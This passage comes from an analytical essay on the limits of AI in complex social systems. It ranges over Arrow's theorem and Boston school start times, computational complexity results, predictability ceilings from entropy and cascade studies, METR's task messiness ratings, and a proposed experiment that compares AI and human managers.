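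Other voting methods can pick a winner here, but they have flaws of their own. Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking, without circles, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking also puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders those two.
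- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

So Boston could not count on a ranking-based survey to produce a coherent public preference for an algorithm to maximise. Despite the theorem, majority voting can still avoid circular preferences in some cases. If each parent at one school has a favourite start time and likes other times less the further they are from it, the median favourite time will beat or tie any other in a majority vote. This does not work for whole timetables, because nobody can put the possible timetables for 125 schools in a single order from early to late, as they can with start times at one school.

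Arrow's theorem also covers only rankings. Boston's survey asked parents and staff to score each time from 1 to 7, and averaging scores avoids the theorem. But the scores have to be comparable between people. The researchers rescaled them so that everyone's favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0, so a parent who would lose a job because of their least favourite time counted the same as one who would be mildly annoyed. The city eventually decided that the average score was not very meaningful.

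Wicked problems and Arrow's theorem both point to a limit on how clearly a group's goals can be defined, but neither gives a reason to think this limit is worse for AI than for people. Boston's officials, for example, had failed to fix school start times for decades before they had an algorithm.

### What other cities did

Two of the MIT researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked with San Francisco, where they deliberately left more of the choices to officials. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, they gave officials a spreadsheet for selecting the constraints they wanted. It produced a new timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston, so officials could see what they would have to give up to meet each demand and change their minds.

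San Francisco adopted new times for all 133 of its schools in 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that most elementary school families and staff who answered a survey approved of the changes. This is good evidence that the process matters and that people can settle such a problem without first agreeing on a formula.

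San Francisco also had an easier task, though. A new state law required later starts for older students, and schools were teaching online because of the pandemic, so families had fewer routines to disrupt. Satisfaction with the outcome averaged 3.26 out of 5, where 3 is neutral, but only 2.98 among African American families, according to an analysis by Georgia Tech.

Some districts have avoided the conflict. AlphaRoute, which sells routing software, says its plan for the Leander school district in Texas needs 21 fewer bus routes without changing any start times. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, moved its high school start times from 7:00 to 8:30 in 2026 and paid for more transport. School Transportation News' *Las Vegas-Area Developing Transportation Plan Ahead of New School Start Times* (2026) puts the cost of buses and drivers at $5.6 million initially and about $5.3 million a year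 after that.

### Language models and agreement

Language models could let many more people explore the options the way San Francisco's officials did. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin tested this in *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), using a simplified version of the San Francisco problem with ten schools and three possible start times, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 timetables. One language model played a parent, principal or other stakeholder with hidden preferences, and another proposed timetables and responded to feedback.

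The simulated stakeholder got a timetable that fully satisfied its preferences in 65% of 436 conversations. With only one message and one reply, this happened 17% of the time, or 26% when the researchers told the stakeholder to share everything relevant in that message. The stakeholders often raised a concern only after seeing a timetable that ignored it, much as Boston's parents did. Real parents may be harder to satisfy, because they have no formula that tells them when a timetable is as good as possible.

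Each of these conversations also helped only one stakeholder. The researchers had designed the stakeholders' preferences so that they would want different timetables, but no one had to accept someone else's choice.

For *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked groups of people in Britain to write down their views on a political question. A language model then drafted several statements that the group might support. The system predicted how each member would rank them and used a voting method to choose one. Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. Arrow's theorem applies to that voting method too, but a method can break one of Arrow's conditions and still usually find a statement that most people like.

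Agreeing on a statement is probably much easier than agreeing on a timetable. Boston's families had largely agreed on the general aims before they saw the start times. A group can endorse later starts for teenagers without requiring any six-year-old to be at school by 7:15.

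## Ways to measure the complexity of a social system

One way to measure complexity is to count the possible outcomes. Boston had about 10¹²⁰ possible school timetables and chess has roughly 10¹²³ possible games, so by this measure the two problems are about equally complex. Yet computers mastered chess, while Boston's parents rejected the timetable a computer produced. Researchers have tried several other ways to measure complexity.

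### Counting positions

The simplest measure is the number of possible positions or sequences of moves. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) gives 765 positions and 26,830 sequences for noughts and crosses. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions and 10¹²³ sequences, and Go has about 10³⁶⁰ sequences.

The larger figures are estimates. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 turns, counting both sides. That gives 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³, possible games. The usual figures for Go are 250 moves and 150 turns.

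These counts show how long it would take to check every possibility. AlphaZero didn't have to check them all, because its network learned which moves were worth considering. It could learn this because similar positions often call for similar moves. This regularity makes the game easier without reducing the count.

The number of possible states of a system is a poor guide to how hard it is to manage or predict. A shop with 100 products and ten possible prices for each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible price lists, far more than the number of chess positions. Shopkeepers cope because the price of soap has little effect on sales of bread. If they considered 100 prices per product instead of ten, the count would rise to 10²⁰⁰, but their job would be about as hard as before. A coin flip has only two outcomes and is still unpredictable.

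### Proofs that a problem is hard

Computer scientists also study how quickly the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. One well-known result concerns Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players can choose between moves at random. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding one is "PPAD-complete" in games with several players. Other researchers soon extended the proof to two-player games.

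A PPAD problem is like searching a building where each room has at most one entrance and one exit. A visitor starts in a room with an exit but no entrance. The visitor can never return to an earlier room, because that room would need an extra entrance, so the walk must end at a room with no exit. But if the building has 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, the walk could take far too long. Finding Nash equilibria is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also solve every other PPAD problem quickly.

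The known methods for finding an equilibrium typically take time that grows exponentially with the size of the game, according to *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026), though nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because linear programming can solve them efficiently once someone has listed the strategies and payoffs. People have no fast method either, which is a reason to doubt that they will reach an equilibrium in a complicated market. The difficulty is therefore not a reason to think AI would do worse than people there.

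Planning can be even harder when several people share a goal but each sees only part of the situation. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000, compared this with planning by a single decision-maker:

| Who decides | What they can see | Complexity class | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
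| One planner | Everything | P | Grows moderately with the problem's size |
| One planner | Part of the situation | PSPACE-complete | Probably exponential |
| Two or more, without sharing information | A different part each | NEXP-complete | Probably doubly exponential |

NEXP contains problems whose solutions can take exponentially long even to write down and check. Mathematicians have proved that the hardest of these problems have no fast general method, which they have not proved for PPAD. "Doubly exponential" means growth like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion when n is 5 and has more than 300 digits when n is 10.

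Suppose Ann and Ben manage two warehouses and cannot talk to each other. Every morning, each sees one of two stock levels and chooses one of two actions. A ten-day plan has to tell Ann what to do after each of 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible histories, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ plans for Ann alone. A single manager who saw both warehouses could work out the best action for each history separately. But Ann's best action depends on what Ben would do after every history he might have seen, and his depends on hers, so a planner has to settle all of these choices together.

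This is a worst-case result, and a real firm may not resemble it. Bernstein and colleagues proved it by turning a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. Two agents each see the location of a different square on a huge floor and have to name a tile for it. They lose a point if their answers could not both belong to a correctly tiled floor, so a perfect plan requires a correct tiling of the whole floor. Firms avoid such problems by dividing work into fairly separate jobs and holding meetings, and they can accept a good but imperfect plan.

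Fraenkel and Lichtenstein published a similar hardness proof for chess in 1981, showing that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero still plays extremely well on the ordinary board, though not perfectly. AI may even have an advantage in the warehouse problem, because copies of an agent could share everything they see and plan as a single agent.

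### Games in which learning never settles

People in institutions rarely calculate an equilibrium. They mostly repeat what has worked before, and Galla and Farmer studied whether this kind of learning settles down. They generated random games in which two players, Alice and Bob, each had 50 possible moves. Alice gives each move i a score Q, which she updates after every round:

new Qᵢ = (1 − α) × old Qᵢ + average payoff of move i against Bob's current strategy

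She then chooses each move with probability

xᵢ = exp(βQᵢ) / Σₖ exp(βQₖ)

Bob does the same. The number α sets how fast players forget. If α is 0.1, a payoff from ten rounds ago counts about 35% as much as a new one. The number β sets how strongly they prefer moves with high scores. If two moves score 3 and 1, a player picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when β is 0.5 and 98% of the time when β is 2.

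The players usually settled on fixed strategies when one player's gain was close to the other's loss and both had short memories. When their payoffs were unrelated and they had long memories, their strategies often kept changing chaotically. According to *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016), chaos becomes more likely as the number of players grows.

Galla and Farmer also estimated how many dimensions the chaos had. When chaos has only a few dimensions, an observer can find a similar moment in the past and expect events to unfold in much the same way, but when it has many, similar moments almost never recur. They conjecture that no method of learning from past data would work in games with high-dimensional chaos, but they did not prove it.

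The University of Manchester's *The reason we lose at games* presented the research as a possible explanation for why people lose at chess and poker. This is misleading, because a player can do very well without settling on a perfect strategy, as AlphaZero did at chess.

The random payoffs also leave out much of what makes institutions predictable, such as contracts, laws and habits. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with experiments on people and concluded that real decisions may be near or inside the chaotic region, but most of those experiments used games with few moves. If some markets are chaotic, human traders will find them just as hard to predict as AI will.

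### Ceilings from entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and an equal choice among eight options has 3. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Song, Qu and colleagues used entropy to estimate how accurately any program could predict a person's location from their past locations.

In one study, researchers used three months of records from about 50,000 mobile phone users, which showed roughly where each person was from hour to hour. To estimate the entropy, they measured how long a stretch of someone's movements had to be before it differed from everything earlier in the record. Someone with a regular routine repeats long stretches and so has low entropy. The typical entropy was about 0.8 bits, which implied that the best possible program would predict someone's location correctly about 93% of the time.

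They converted entropy into accuracy with a relation named after the information theorist Robert Fano. If a person could be in any of N places and the entropy is S, the highest possible share of correct guesses, Π, satisfies

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right, and the last term measures the uncertainty about where the person is when the guess is wrong.

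Suppose there are ten possible places and 1 bit of entropy. The right-hand side is 1.03 when Π is 0.86 and 0.97 when Π is 0.87, so the ceiling, where it equals 1, is about 86.5%.

Even the best program may fall far short of this 86.5% ceiling. If someone flips a coin each evening to choose between the gym and the pub, the entropy is also 1 bit, but no program can expect to be right more than half the time. A program can reach 86.5% only if one place is much more likely than the rest and the other nine are equally likely.

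Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2017), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, pointed out that predictability ceilings above 90% mostly reflect people staying where they are. A program can predict that someone asleep at 3 a.m. will be in the same place at 4 a.m. without knowing anything about their plans. When they considered only the next place a person would move to, the ceiling fell to about 71%.

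Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, found that some neural networks predicted people's locations more accurately than the supposed upper limit on predictability allowed. They argued that the usual way of estimating entropy misses long-term patterns, which makes people look less predictable than they are.

Even a correct estimate would apply only to forecasts based on past locations, and a forecast that also used someone's diary could do better. The method also needs a long record of similar events, which firms lack for rare decisions such as mergers.

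### Running the same world several times

Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured unpredictability more directly in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website, the Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In all, 14,341 people took part in two experiments.

The researchers assigned each visitor at random to one of nine separate copies of the site, called worlds. In eight worlds, visitors could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Visitors to the ninth saw no download counts. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between the eight came from chance and from visitors influencing each other.

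The researchers measured each song's unpredictability as the average gap between its shares of downloads in every pair of worlds. If a song gets 8%, 5% and 2% of the downloads in three worlds, the gaps are 3, 3 and 6 percentage points, and its unpredictability is 4 points. Unpredictability was higher when visitors could see the download counts. It rose further in the second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of popularity.

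The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts. It came first in one of the other worlds and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well.

Someone who knew everything about the songs, but not what the first few visitors would choose, could not have predicted these differences. The differences are therefore a direct estimate of irreducible error, which would limit the predictions of a record company's executives as much as those of an AI. The amount of error probably depends on the setting, because these songs were unknown and unadvertised. Researchers can rerun a whole society this way only if it is simulated, as in Freeciv.

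### How far a post will spread

Social media provide a test with far more data. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times people on Twitter would repost a link, using only information available before the link started to spread. Forecasting is much easier after that point but less useful to someone deciding what to make. For example, a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings but comes too late to help the studio choose a script.

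Martin and colleagues divide success into skill, which covers everything stable about a post and its author, and luck. The share of the variation due to luck is

F = average variance among posts with equal skill / variance among all posts

The highest possible R² is 1 − F, where F is the share of the variance that is due to luck. Suppose half of someone's posts are news, which get 0 or 4 reposts, and half are jokes, which get 6 or 10, with all four results equally likely. The best forecast is 2 reposts for news and 8 for jokes. It is always off by 2, so the variance due to luck is 4. The variance in reposts across all the posts is 13, so F is 4/13, or 31%, and R² cannot exceed 0.69.

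The researchers applied this idea to 852 million posts from February 2015.

| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| The link's content and past popularity | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | About 0.2 |
| Facts about the user, including the success of earlier posts | 0.42 |
| All information, for posts with complete records | 0.48 |

The success of a user's earlier posts predicted the success of a new one almost as well as all the available information combined. Martin and colleagues therefore suspect that much of the remaining variation is luck. But their program used little information about a post beyond its topic and source, and a current language model could also assess whether it was funny or moving. The 0.48 is one method's result from 2016, so the true ceiling could be higher.

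To study the ceiling itself, they simulated posts spreading like an infection through a network of 7 million users. When all posts were equally infectious and the forecaster knew everything about the starting conditions, R² reached 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15% between posts, R² fell to 0.60, probably because the more infectious posts sometimes spread enormously and sometimes hardly at all. In one case, raising the error in the forecaster's estimate of infectiousness from 20% to 30% lowered R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

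These ceilings depend on the simulation's assumptions, and a few huge successes can strongly affect R². The simulation is still good evidence that perfect knowledge of a post and its author might leave a lot of uncertainty about the post's success.

### METR's messiness ratings

The evaluation group METR has a measure that is closer to everyday office work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues gave tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity one point for each of 16 features that make real work messy. The table lists six of these features, with an example of how each might arise in a firm.

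| Feature | What the raters looked for | Example in a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Changing environment | The situation changes even if the agent does nothing | A competitor cuts its prices |
| Real-time coordination | The agent has to work with others or manage several things at once | A product launch involves three departments |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weak performer could easily do permanent damage early on | Someone emails the wrong price to every customer |
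| Unclear causes | It is hard to tell what the agent's own actions achieved | Ice cream sales rise during an advertising campaign and a heatwave |
| Unclear scoring | The agent does not know how much each aim counts | A manager wants both speed and quality |
| Exploitable weaknesses | Opponents take advantage of poor choices | A supplier notices that the buyer never compares prices |

Other features include limited resources, unfamiliar situations and answers that are hard to check. A few, such as whether an agent has to modify itself, have little to do with institutions.

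The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After they allowed for how long each task took people, each extra point lowered the agents' success rate by about 8.1%.

However, the agents improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups. This is evidence against a lasting barrier, at least for the mild kinds of messiness in these tasks.

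Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in the 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this half is closer to real work. But messier tasks also tended to be longer, so messiness does not explain the whole gap between the halves. Kwa and colleagues add that they rated messiness using features they expected to trouble the models of the time, which could exaggerate its effect and make the ratings less useful for newer models.

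Messiness can also make work harder for people. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues changed a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of files. They replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and stopped telling the searcher which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the file called it the "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. With vaguer instructions, it searched more widely.

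Kwa and colleagues also compared newcomers with insiders on real problems in METR's own code. METR's staff solved them 5 to 18 times faster than skilled contractors who had not seen the code. In one case, a staff member took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81. Much of AI's apparent difficulty with an institution may therefore be the difficulty any newcomer would have.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, that its tasks are still much cleaner than most paid work. It adds that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. In March, METR (2026) called the choice of tasks, including their messiness, the most important source of uncertainty in its results.

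METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single round of results cannot show whether this gap is closing.

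In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that progress on messy work is slower than METR's main trend. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted. This data is closer to real work than METR's tasks, although staff may also have started giving AI harder jobs as it improved.

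### Adding one feature at a time

Messiness ratings combine many difficulties, and few of the tests give people and AI exactly the same work. A better experiment would start with one simple simulated business, such as the vending machine in Vending-Bench, and add one difficulty at a time.

In the basic version, customers would follow a fixed formula, and players would see all the relevant information and get unlimited practice. Researchers could then change one thing:

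| Change | Main limit it tests |
|---|---|
| Add random events that nobody can foresee | Prediction |
| Allow only one practice year | Learning |
| Make competitors respond to the player's prices | Learning |
| Leave some facts in the heads of staff who share them only with people they trust | Access |
| Give the shop two owners who disagree about its purpose | Goals |

People and AI would play every version with the same tools and the same amount of practice. The number to look at is how much more the AI's score falls than the human score when researchers add a feature. Here are two invented results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

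| Version | AI score | Human score | Extra loss for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic business | 80 | 70 | – |
| Competitors respond | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Staff hold key facts | 50 | 65 | 25 |

Responsive competitors make the business harder to run for both AI and people, so they would not be a distinct barrier. The facts held by staff might be one, since they lower AI's score by 30 points and people's by only five. Researchers would then repeat the test with newer models. If AI's extra loss fell from 25 points to 15 and then to 5, the barrier would be disappearing.

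Recruiting enough people would be expensive. If scores typically vary by 20 points from one player to another, the researchers would need about 125 people and 125 AI runs for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of 10 points. They would need fewer people if the same ones played both versions, though practice on one might help with the other.

The features may also interact. For example, a single practice year might be enough if competitors never react but far too little if they do. Testing every combination of five features would take 32 versions (2⁵), so researchers would probably test each feature alone and then a few combinations that are common in real firms.

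Parts of this design already exist. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) varies the length of a task and tracks how an agent's failures change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes UniClawBench, in which a simulated user makes ambiguous requests and changes the requirements partway through. To detect a distinct barrier, researchers would also need people to do the same tasks under the same conditions.

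Real people should play at least some of the staff and customers. Language models in those roles may be unusually easy for other language models to understand, and human players might find them strange. The human managers should include both newcomers and people who know the business, because METR's staff were so much faster than its contractors.

The version with two owners needs a different kind of score, because a fixed formula would settle their disagreement in advance. The owners could judge the year's results separately, and the researchers could report both verdicts, along with whether the owners would keep the manager for another year.
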